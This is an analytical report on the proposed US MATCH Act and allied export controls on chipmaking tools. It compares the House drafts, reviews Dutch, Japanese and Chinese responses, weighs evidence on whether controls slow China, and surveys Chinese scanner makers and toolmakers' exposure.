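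The list of tools shrank most. The April bill named cryogenic etchers, which cut deep holes in very cold wafers, and machines that make through-silicon vias, the vertical connections in stacked memory. Lawmakers dropped the blanket ban on cryogenic etchers in committee, according to Tom's Hardware. Baumgartner's June text names neither type of tool, so it covers them only where they fit the main US entries. That could matter for AI chips, because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) depends on through-silicon vias and is the best-documented limit on Huawei's output.

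The June text takes its entry for immersion scanners from the node-agnostic list but removes one condition, apparently the overlay limit. American companies would therefore face hardly any new country-wide bans, since none of them makes scanners. Tokyo Electron could keep selling ordinary etchers to unlisted 28 nm fabs.

The lists of fabs also differ in ways that would affect Huawei. The April bill covers plants that share an owner with a named company or manufacture at its direction, which fits the fabs Huawei is said to control. It also covers companies that have a joint venture or research agreement with a named company. That clause is not limited to factories in China, so, read literally, it could cover a European plant whose owner does research with CXMT.

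The June text has no such clause and names neither Huawei nor Hua Hong. Officials would have to determine that a fab makes advanced chips before adding it. The same difficulty let American companies equip Hua Hong's Fab 6 as a 28 nm plant. The narrower text is easier to defend to allies, but it leaves open the route through new companies.

Both House texts exempt existing plants in China owned by foreign companies, such as South Korean memory makers. Neither covers a type of tool that China already makes in high volume and to a comparable standard, unless the text names it. Polishing machines are the type most likely to be excluded under this rule.

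### What the deadline would require

The deadline is tight, since only one of the four earlier allied rules, the Dutch one of 2025, came into force within 150 days of the American rule it followed. All four covered less than the act requires. If the president signed the defence bill on 31 December, the 150 days would end on 30 May 2027 and the 240 days on 28 August. The longest possible extension under the June text would run to 27 October.

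Officials would also have to certify that every allied supplier country had acted, not just the Netherlands and Japan. The April bill defines these as friendly countries that make covered tools or their components. Germany probably qualifies because Zeiss makes ASML's lenses. If a country did not act, officials would have to list it and extend US controls to its exports. The United States could lift those controls once the country adopted its own.

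An ally's controls need only have "the same practical effect" as American ones, so the Netherlands could in principle comply by refusing licences under its present rules. Under the June text, US officials could keep their certification to Congress confidential, which would suit a government that wanted to tighten quietly. But Washington would have to watch how the Dutch used their discretion. The June text would require officials to reimpose US controls if an ally weakened its own through the way it administers licences.

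According to Eastland, negotiators made minimal changes to the act in the combined defence bill, and US officials would still negotiate with allies before imposing controls abroad. Companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools, but would not face an outright ban. The June text has a similar rule, but it requires officials to certify that sales to the covered fabs face a presumption of denial, and then that servicing licences get "the same standard". If the final bill keeps that wording, officials could read it as a presumption against servicing too.

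### The sponsors' case, and the president's freedom

The sponsors argue that Chinese firms exploit differences between American and allied rules, and that American toolmakers lose business as a result. Broadband Breakfast quotes Bill Huizenga, who chairs the House subcommittee on export controls, as saying that China uses American and allied machines to modernise its military. In November, the chairmen of the House committees on foreign affairs, intelligence and the CCP jointly asked Congress to include the act in the defence bill.

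The toolmakers' sales figures support the companies' claims about the difference in rules. The argument about fair competition is sound for etching and deposition tools, but not for lithography scanners, because no American company makes them.

Opponents in the United States object to Congress deciding the matter. Presidents have traditionally set export controls, and ChinaTalk warns that the act would make the current ones almost impossible to change, because no later administration could undo them alone. Tom's Hardware notes that Commerce officials could no longer choose to license sales to the named firms. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urges Congress to keep measures that could harm the AI chip industry out of the defence bill.

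Their concern is reasonable, because the act would rule out a bargain over scanners like the one that suspended the Affiliates Rule.

The drafts constrain the president less than the word "immutable" suggests. Both House texts would expire five years after becoming law. Officials would decide which Chinese fabs count as advanced and whether an ally's rules have the same effect as American ones. The June text would also let them choose among several ways to apply US controls to foreign machines.

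A firm deadline set by law might also help American negotiators by making their threat more believable. The Dutch have less reason to concede anything if they think the president may change his mind. But the deadline helps only if the allies have something to gain by agreeing. Under the act, an ally that complies avoids American jurisdiction but loses the same sales as one that refuses.

### The Dutch and European response

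The Dutch government wants to stop the act altogether. Foreign minister Tom Berendsen said so in Beijing on 25 November, and the next day Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", according to Quell. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the plan "extremely unwise" in Paris on 2 December and intends to write to Congress, according to UA.News' *Premier Holandii nazwał amerykański projekt ustawy o chipach skrajnie nierozważnym*. Handelsblatt's *Chipkonzern* reported that Dutch members of parliament have already sent their own letter calling the provisions blackmail of close allies.

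Money explains part of this, but the Dutch government's main objection is to American jurisdiction. In written answers to parliament, it said that it opposed the act's effect outside the United States and had told both Congress and the administration so. That may be why the Dutch rejected the concession on servicing. They did so, and Sjoerdsma confirmed that their position had not changed, according to Trading Center's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*, which cites Bloomberg. The concession was also worth little commercially, because servicing brings in at most about a sixth of what ASML earns in China and ASML would still need Washington's permission to do the work.

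If Congress passes the act anyway, the Dutch government would consider how to counter its application. One option is to persuade the administration not to enforce it, since the Commerce Department would write the regulations and decide which cases to bring. The drafts apply a section of existing law that shields export control rules from most court challenges, so an American toolmaker would find it hard to sue for stricter enforcement. Congress could demand reports and hold hearings but couldn't make BIS fine ASML.

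The European Commission supports the Dutch. Trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič and several ministers raised the issue with Šefčovič's American counterpart, Jamieson Greer, on 30 November. Šefčovič said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. ABC Color reports that Greer was willing to continue the discussion.

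Šefčovič also said there had been no leakage under European controls. That may be true in that there is no public evidence of ASML breaking Dutch law, but Dutch law largely allowed its sales to Chinese firms on US lists. The two sides disagree about which sales to restrict, so better European enforcement wouldn't settle the dispute.

France's trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said that all EU instruments remained available but that Paris would not act impulsively. Two of them could apply here. The blocking statute forbids European companies to obey certain foreign laws, and the anti-coercion instrument allows trade measures against a country that puts economic pressure on a member state. If the EU used the blocking statute, ASML would have to break either European or American law whenever BIS refused a licence. The EU used the statute in 2018 to protect trade with Iran, but many large European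 companies facing a similar choice left Iran because they feared losing the American market.

### What Japan would have to change

Japan might have to rewrite more of its rules than the Netherlands, although European politicians have led the public opposition. The Netherlands could do much of what the act demands by refusing licences it already requires, while Japan would have to add controls on sales to particular fabs and on repairs.

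The effect on Tokyo Electron depends heavily on the draft. Under the April bill, it could not sell the node-agnostic tools to any Chinese-owned fab unless officials took those tools off the list, which could put much of its Chinese business at risk. Under the June text, it would lose ordinary sales only to the covered fabs. Firms already on a US list, a rough proxy for those fabs, accounted for less than a quarter of its sales to China in 2024. Nikon would lose its sales of immersion scanners to Chinese-owned fabs under either draft.

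Japan may not need a new law to restrict sales to particular buyers. The trade ministry could apply its October 2025 rule on goods for conventional weapons to certain advanced fabs. It would first have to accept the American argument that advanced chips made for phones and data centres also serve the Chinese armed forces. A ban on repairs would probably need a separate change to Japan's controls on technology.

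### How China could retaliate

China's strongest leverage is its control over raw materials. In December 2024, the day after Washington announced its rule on foreign-made tools, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It later suspended the ban as part of the trade truce.

China's rare earth rules of October 2025, also suspended, were closer to an FDPR. They required a Chinese licence for some foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. Chinese officials were to review applications case by case if they involved advanced chips or the tools that make them. Scanners and many other tools use rare earth magnets in their motors, so China could delay production at the same companies that Washington wants to restrict.

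Beijing could also punish companies individually, using this year's decrees against complying with foreign sanctions. A servicing ban would force ASML to break many contracts at once. A licence requirement would reduce that risk, since ASML could keep working at any fab Washington approved. The company would still have to explain each refusal to a Chinese customer, and perhaps to a Chinese court.

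China has an interest in rewarding the Netherlands for resisting, and after Berendsen's visit to Beijing the two countries issued a declaration reaffirming their consultations on export controls. China is more likely to retaliate against American companies, especially if the act becomes law shortly before the Affiliates Rule is due to return on 10 January 2027.

Chinese chipmakers could also respond more simply, by buying scanners before the deadline. At the recent rate of about 90 a year, they would import 37 more in 150 days, 59 in 240 days and 74 in 300 days. Adding 74 would enlarge the present fleet by more than a fifth, and buyers would probably try to speed up their orders. To get the extension, US officials would have to tell Congress what they had done to prevent stockpiling. But until American controls took effect, only the Dutch government could refuse licences for ASML's scanners.

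## Judging whether the controls work

Supporters of the MATCH Act say the current controls have slowed China and should go further. ASML says tighter controls would mainly speed up China's own toolmakers. Both claims depend on what Chinese firms would have done if Washington and its allies had restricted nothing. Nobody can observe that, so anyone assessing the controls has to rely on indicators they should affect, and allow for everything else that affects those indicators.

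| Measure | Recent figure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in process generations | Two in 2019, three in 2025 | Depends on how one classes SMIC's newest process |
| Advanced output | 20,000 to 60,000 wafers a month | Can rise while the controls still hold it down |
| Yield | About 40%, against the usual 80% | Depends on die size and experience as well as tools |
| Chinese share of tool sales in China | Over a quarter in 2026 | Also rises if foreign firms simply sell less |
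| Toolmakers' income and research budgets | Chinese toolmakers' revenue is growing fast | Follows the whole chip market |

Output and yield are the measures closest to what Washington cares about, but SMIC publishes neither for its advanced lines. Output also has no natural baseline. If SMIC doubles its advanced capacity in a year, critics can call the controls a failure, and supporters can reply that capacity would have quadrupled without them.

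Measures of the controls' direct effects, such as lost tool sales, are more reliable than measures of their effect on chip production, but less informative. Chinese orders for ASML's NXT:2050i fell to zero after the Dutch began requiring licences, which shows that the rule stopped those sales but not how many advanced chips China failed to make as a result.

### The evidence that controls slow China

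McGuire told Congress that SMIC was only two generations behind the leading chipmakers in 2019 and three behind by November 2025. He put the gap at five generations for the best node that China can make without capacity limits. He appears to count 14, 10, 7, 5, 3 and 2 nm as successive generations. In 2019 SMIC had just started making 14 nm chips and TSMC was at 7 nm. By late 2025 SMIC was at 7 nm and TSMC at 2 nm.

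This count is fragile because it changes only by whole generations. McGuire testified around the time the first phones with SMIC's N+3 chips went on sale. If N+3 counts as a 5 nm process, the gap is back to two generations and has not widened. N+3 is 18% less dense than TSMC's N5, so McGuire's count is slightly fairer.

Measuring the lag in years avoids the problem. TSMC began making 16 nm chips in 2015 and 7 nm chips in 2018, and SMIC followed with comparable processes, each about four years later. TSMC's N5 went into production in 2020, and more than six years later SMIC still sells nothing as dense. The lag held steady for two generations, then grew with the first one for which TSMC relied heavily on EUV.

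That timing points to the EUV ban in particular. In 2019 the US government persuaded the Dutch to cancel a licence for SMIC's EUV scanner, according to CSIS. The later rules on etching, deposition and inspection tools may also have slowed SMIC, but the lag in years can't separate their effect from that of the EUV ban. SMIC might have fallen behind even without controls. GlobalFoundries, which could buy any tool it wanted, gave up on 7 nm in 2018 because of the cost.

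McGuire also estimated that China's best AI processor had 20% of the processing power of the best American one in 2025, and expected that share to fall to 4% by the end of 2027, based on the published plans of Huawei and Nvidia. The comparison reflects chip design, memory and packaging as well as chipmaking tools, so it is better evidence that China is behind than that equipment controls are the reason.

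For phones the gap looks smaller. Kwang and Lee report in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that SemiAnalysis judged the Kirin 9030 Pro, Huawei's first N+3 chip, to be about level at launch with a three-year-old flagship Android phone.

### The evidence that controls speed up substitution

The Hindustan Times reported a Bernstein estimate that Chinese toolmakers had less than 10% of their home market in 2021. Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV* gives Bernstein's figure for 2026 as 28% and its forecast for 2028 as 52%.

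Estimates of Chinese toolmakers' share for the same year can differ widely because they count different things. The Chinese research firm Jiwei puts the 2025 share at about 23% of the money Chinese fabs spent on new tools but 35% of the tools installed, according to 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*. If both figures describe the same machines, the average Chinese tool costs a little over half as much as the average foreign one, which makes sense because the most expensive machines, the scanners, are nearly all foreign. The share of tools installed was up from about 25% a year earlier, according to Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*.

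| Year | Chinese share | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Under 10% of sales | Bernstein |
| 2023 | 9.6% of sales | CSIS |
| 2023 | 15% of sales | Bernstein |
| 2025 | 23% of sales | Jiwei |
| 2025 | 35% of tools installed | Jiwei |
| 2026 | 28% of sales | Bernstein |
| 2028 (forecast) | 52% of sales | Bernstein |

Estimates from a single source are the best basis for showing a trend. By Bernstein's figures, the share grew by about three percentage points a year up to 2023 and has grown by more than four a year since. In proportional terms, growth was no faster after 2023 than before it, although the larger yearly gains look like an acceleration after the American rules of October 2022.

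The share can also rise without Chinese toolmakers selling more. From 23%, it would rise to about 28% if foreign firms' sales fell by a quarter. Some drop in those sales was likely in any case, because Chinese fabs had been stockpiling.

Government pressure also raises the share. VietNamNet's *Trung Quốc vượt mục tiêu tự chủ thiết bị bán dẫn* reports that the industry ministry refunds up to 15% of what chipmakers spend on Chinese tools, on top of the rule that at least half the equipment for new production lines must be bought domestically.

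Prices also help in judging whether the controls work. *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that nine of the ten listed Chinese toolmakers increased their revenue by between 13.9% and 49.1% in the first half of 2026, but most of their gross margins didn't rise with it. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins* cites an analyst at the investment bank Needham who blames price cutting among Chinese suppliers at fabs that foreign firms used to serve. AMEC's gross margin fell to 39.2% in 2025, and Naura's fell to 41.4% in the first nine months of that year. Those margins are still comfortable and leave plenty of money for research.

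### Plans older than the controls

Beijing set its targets in September 2015, almost three years before the first big American chip controls. The House Select Committee on the CCP and CSIS both stress this timing, which is the largest objection to blaming the controls. The table below gives the targets as CSIS lists them, and its right-hand column shows what has happened since.

| Target in the 2015 roadmap | Deadline | Result |
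|---|---|---|
| Half of 90–32 nm process equipment made in China | 2020 | Almost certainly missed |
| Half of 90 nm lithography machines made in China | 2020 | Missed |
| 30% of 20–14 nm process equipment made in China | 2025 | Unknown, since nobody publishes shares by node |
| Chinese immersion DUV scanners | 2025 | First production reported in July 2026 |
| Chinese EUV scanners | 2030 | A prototype that has made no chips |

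China missed the 2020 targets when it could still buy almost any foreign tool except EUV scanners, so being behind schedule now is weak evidence that the controls are working. The same record also supports the argument that the controls pushed Chinese chipmakers toward domestic tools. They had the plans and the subsidies before 2020 but still bought mostly foreign tools. They bought Chinese tools in quantity only once they had reason to doubt their foreign suppliers.

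YMTC is an example of how that happened. In 2019 the NAND maker and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full time to remove American technology from its production, though no significant US control yet applied to the company. CSIS takes this as evidence that fear of controls was enough to prompt the work. US suppliers had provided about half of YMTC's equipment before the 2022 restrictions, and it is now moving towards fabs with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

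The evidence from research spending is less clear. CSIS added up the research budgets of the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers and found that they grew very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. One possible explanation is that the early controls made Chinese customers and officials keener on domestic tools without cutting off American parts and experts, while the later ones did cut them off. Another is that stockpiling foreign machines left less money for Chinese ones. CSIS says its data, which leaves out Huawei's own toolmakers, can't show which is right.

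Comparing types of tool doesn't show whether controls encourage copying, either. *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Tavenner, 2026) finds from 2025 data that Chinese firms gained most in ion implanters, deposition, and etching and cleaning, while lithography remained one of their weakest areas. CSIS points more broadly to solar panels and electric cars, where China advanced fastest without controls. But governments restrict the machines that are hardest to copy, so slow Chinese progress on those would be expected whether or not controls encourage copying.

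The controls seem to have considerably changed what fabs were willing to buy, with little effect on Beijing's aims. In etching and deposition, where Chinese tools were nearly good enough, this probably led fabs to switch to them some years earlier. The effect has been much smaller in lithography, because until recently there was no Chinese immersion scanner to buy.

### Who makes Chinese scanners

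| Company | Origin | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SMEE | Shanghai, 2002, state-backed | Sells dry scanners for older and less demanding layers |
| AMIES | Split off from SMEE in February 2025 | Sells lithography machines for chip packaging |
| Yuliangsheng | Affiliate of SiCarrier, reportedly 2022 | SMIC has tested its 28 nm immersion scanner since 2025 |
| Aishengna | Shanghai, August 2023, state-owned | Builds immersion scanners with teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng |

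SMEE was responsible for building a Chinese DUV scanner for two decades. It built a 193 nm machine for 90 nm chips in 2011 but has sold hardly any. In December 2023 one of its shareholders posted an announcement of a machine for 28 nm chips, then took it down. A government contract in December 2025 set off similar rumours, but the machine turned out to be a 248 nm model for 110 nm chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

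The company now makes larger claims for its dry machines, which use 248 nm or 365 nm light. At a Shanghai trade fair in November, it said that several had together processed more than 10 million wafers on Chinese production lines and were running over 92% of the time, according to Global Times' *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*. If each machine exposes about a million wafers a year, five machines would need two years to process that many. The figures would still be a real advance on SMEE's earlier record if accurate, but they come from the company, and none of these machines can print the fine layers of a 28 nm chip.

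AMIES took over SMEE's business in packaging, the stage where chips are joined and enclosed, which needs much coarser patterns. It also received several thousand of SMEE's patents. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, notes that Washington put SMEE on the Entity List in 2022 but has not listed AMIES. In December 2025, a month after the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, SMEE started selling AMIES its whole stake in two subsidiaries. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET says that the split may have had ordinary business reasons, but that it created a company that can buy American goods more easily than SMEE could.

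Yuliangsheng and Aishengna matter more for advanced chips. On 27 July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed Shanghai company had begun making immersion scanners. Two days later *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, identified the company as Aishengna. The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. It has no website and has said nothing in public. Reuters relied on one anonymous source, who said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's.

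Accounts differ on how far along the first machines are. The Information's sources expected deliveries by the end of the year, but DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had already delivered all five and that 28 nm trials had begun. TrendForce reports secondhand that a few critical parts still come from Japan and that late deliveries by Chinese suppliers had slowed production.

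### From a working machine to a working production line

Five delivered scanners are still some way from a supply that fabs can depend on. The day after the first report, analysts at JP Morgan Chase wrote that what counted was yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafers. The consultant Paul Triolo said that running such a machine round the clock for a whole year is very difficult (quoted in Liu, 2026, *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*). The RAND Forecasting Initiative uses a specific threshold, asking whether a Chinese immersion scanner can expose at least 140 wafers an hour. ASML's 1980Di exposes 275 an hour.

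A scanner also needs other equipment around it. Tom's Hardware goes through what China lacks:

- The track, which coats and develops the resist, has to match the scanner closely. Tokyo Electron had 89% of the world market in 2022. The Chinese firm Kingsemi makes tracks for 28 nm and is working on 14 nm.
- Chinese suppliers have under 1% of the market for resist that works with immersion scanners.
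- The laser maker RSLaser has a prototype for 90 nm and 65 nm scanners. An immersion machine for 28 nm needs a much better one.

Japanese companies could supply the first two and a Japanese laser firm could supply the third, so a Chinese scanner reduces China's dependence on the Netherlands more than on Japan.

Published forecasts are far apart, partly because they describe different milestones.

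| Forecast by | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| UBS | Immersion scanners in high-volume production | 2028 to 2031 |
| AI Futures Project | 7 nm-capable immersion scanners in large-scale commercial use | 2032 to 2038, median 2035 |
| UBS | EUV scanners | Unlikely before 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | EUV scanners making 5 nm chips in large-scale commercial use | 2037 to 2044 |

UBS, whose forecast TrendForce summarises, bases its view partly on a surge in Chinese patents for light sources and lasers. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, from June 2026, makes two estimates using ASML's history. The first starts from the 27 to 30 years the world's industry took to get from early DUV machines to 7 nm production in 2018. Adding that to the start of SMEE's efforts gives a range from 2032 (30 years from 2002) to 2038 (27 years from 2011). The second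 matches Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype to ASML's machines of about 2007. From there, ASML took 8 years to reach the 1980Di and TSMC took 11 to start 7 nm production, which gives 2033 to 2036.

Both methods probably give dates that are too late. ASML and TSMC didn't reach 7 nm until 2018, partly because nobody had a use for it earlier, and a follower doesn't have to wait for the market. AI Futures Project lists other reasons China could move faster, including former ASML staff, stolen designs and better AI tools for writing and testing the software that a scanner's overlay depends on heavily. It also lists reasons China could take longer, above all that Chinese chipmakers have avoided domestic scanners. A Chinese executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had ever dared to turn one on in its fab. ASML improved its machines by working closely with TSMC on real wafers.

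A Chinese scanner could help SMIC's advanced production long before it can print a 7 nm layer. The fab can use its ASML machines for more demanding work if the Chinese scanner takes over the layers of a 28 nm chip. If Aishengna keeps to its plan, it will have built 25 machines by the end of 2027. They could do the work of about 13 of ASML's 1980Di scanners, or 4% of China's present fleet, if each exposed 140 wafers an hour and broke down no more often than an ASML machine.

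### EUV

The Chinese EUV prototype that Reuters described in December 2025 fills nearly a whole factory floor and could generate light, but it had made no working chips. ASML had machines at a similar stage in 2006 to 2008 and reached commercial production in 2019. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a Chinese EUV light source at a fair, with a claimed output of more than 15 watts, compared with about 250 watts for ASML's production machines from 2018, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. The company didn't switch it on there, and seems to have measured its power at a point in the machine that gives a higher figure than ASML's method. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* warns that Chinese local governments have political reasons to advertise such projects, and that many become technical dead ends that keep absorbing money.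 On this evidence, a 2030 deadline for EUV looks out of reach.

### What the toolmakers stand to lose

| Company | Chinese share of revenue | Year before |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Electron (year to March 2026) | 34% | – |
| Lam Research (2025) | 34% | 42% |
| KLA (2025) | 33% | 43% |
| Applied Materials (2025) | 30% | 37% |
| ASML (2026 forecast) | about 20% | 33% |

The figures for the American companies come from Tom's Hardware, and those for Tokyo Electron and ASML come from TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026). ASML is the least exposed of the five, though the Dutch government has objected most strongly.

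A new law would take away only part of what these companies earn in China, especially under the narrower June draft of the MATCH Act. Tokyo Electron's exposure to a servicing ban is hard to judge because the company doesn't say how much of the ¥626 billion it earned worldwide from parts, maintenance and modifications last year came from advanced Chinese fabs.

The existing controls have already cost the American firms sales. Applied's finance chief told analysts that restrictions had closed off about 10% of the Chinese market in its 2024 financial year and more than double that in 2025. If Applied would have won the same share of the closed part of the market as it did of the rest, it lost a little over $2 billion in sales in 2025, or about 7% of its revenue.

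Whether losing Chinese sales hurts toolmakers' research depends on demand elsewhere, which is very strong at present. The Japanese industry association expects Japanese toolmakers' sales to grow 26% this financial year. ASML plans to raise its immersion capacity by 30% in 2027, and some of its customers are already discussing orders for 2029 and 2030. ASML could now sell other customers many of the scanners that China couldn't buy. In a slump it couldn't, and the loss would fall on research budgets already under strain.

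The companies' revenue doesn't reflect the harm to American workers. CSIS compared the three US firms' sales in China with US exports there. The two amounts were almost equal in 2016, but by 2024 sales were 3.1 times exports because the companies had moved production for Chinese customers out of the United States. Some did so to stay outside US rules that covered only goods shipped from America. In 2025 direct American shipments of tools to China fell by another 34%, to about $2 billion, while Chinese customs recorded more than $9 billion of such equipment from Singapore and Malaysia.

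Foreign toolmakers will probably lose market share in China whatever Congress does. Goldman Sachs expects Chinese spending on wafer-making equipment to grow from $44.3 billion in 2026 to $60.7 billion in 2028. If that forecast and Bernstein's forecast of market shares are both right, Chinese toolmakers' sales would grow two and a half times in those two years and foreign firms' sales would fall by about 9%. The revenue at stake in the MATCH Act is therefore likely to shrink as a share of the Chinese market.

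### The supply of older chips

Tighter controls on immersion scanners would also affect the supply of cheap chips to the rest of the world. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, according to the Hindustan Times. McGuire puts its share of a broader category, all chips at 28 nm and older nodes, at 34% in 2023, rising to 47% by 2027. A ban on new scanners would slow the growth of supply without cutting what fabs already make, but a ban on servicing could reduce their current output.

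Other countries could build the missing capacity, but it would take time. CSIS says foreign companies are wary of investing in older nodes because they fear Chinese overcapacity. A ban would reduce that fear, which is partly why McGuire wants one. Until the new fabs opened, carmakers and appliance makers would pay more for chips.

Memory is the more urgent case. Contract prices for DRAM nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, and TrendForce projected a further rise of about 60% in the second, which would have roughly tripled them in six months. CXMT has been adding capacity so fast that it could soon be almost as large as Micron, the American memory maker. Its newest DRAM needs immersion scanners, so its growth depends on buying them. The April draft of the MATCH Act would stop it from buying more, and from having its existing ones serviced without a license. While prices are this high,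 a government that bans those sales should expect complaints from its own computer and phone makers.

### Would the MATCH Act speed up Chinese rivals?

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said on 14 October that the act would speed up China's development of competing technology. He said that limiting immersion sales "might slow down China, but it's not going to stop" it from building its own equipment, according to The Vanguard USA. ASML has an obvious interest in making this claim. Dassen told investors in 2024 that ASML's forecasts did not depend on which country made the world's wafers, which seems hard to reconcile with a warning that losing China would do great damage.

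There is good reason to think he is right about the direction. A Chinese scanner maker most needs customers who will run its machines on real wafers and report the faults, and so far Chinese fabs have preferred ASML's machines. A source quoted in Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* says most production lines still use ASML or Nikon machines, even if only older models. A ban would remove that option, and fabs would have to work with Aishengna, as YMTC did with Chinese makers of other tools after it lost its American suppliers.

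A ban is less likely to make Beijing try harder. China's main chip fund has about $48 billion for its third phase and has named lithography as a priority, and Beijing set up Aishengna nearly three years before the act was introduced. A ban would also hinder China's lithography work in some ways. If it covered parts, Aishengna could lose the Japanese components it still uses. Chinese engineers would have fewer new ASML machines to learn from, though they already have hundreds.

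Even if he is right that the ban would speed things up, it would have to do so by a great deal to leave China with more scanners than it would otherwise have. At the rate of 2024 and 2025, Chinese fabs would buy about 360 immersion scanners from ASML between 2027 and 2030. If Aishengna had the whole home market to itself and doubled its output every year from the 20 machines planned for 2027, it would have made 300 by the end of 2030, most of them in the last year. Those machines would probably be worse than the ones ASML would have sold, and some of them would have been made without a ban.

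After 2030 the balance could shift in China's favour. A Chinese firm making 160 immersion scanners a year would outproduce ASML, which expects to ship about 130 this year, and the allies would have permanently lost their control over the supply of these machines. This is the real risk in Dassen's warning. It matters most to governments concerned about the 2030s and should carry less weight for a government chiefly worried about how many AI chips China makes before 2030.

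The first evidence will come from the fabs. If, soon after a ban, SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT order many more Aishengna machines than the 20 planned for 2027 and keep them running on production wafers, Dassen will have been right about the speed. AI Futures Project also advises watching what chipmakers install and ignoring announcements of new machines. If orders grow just as quickly without a ban, that would suggest Beijing's own plans are driving them.
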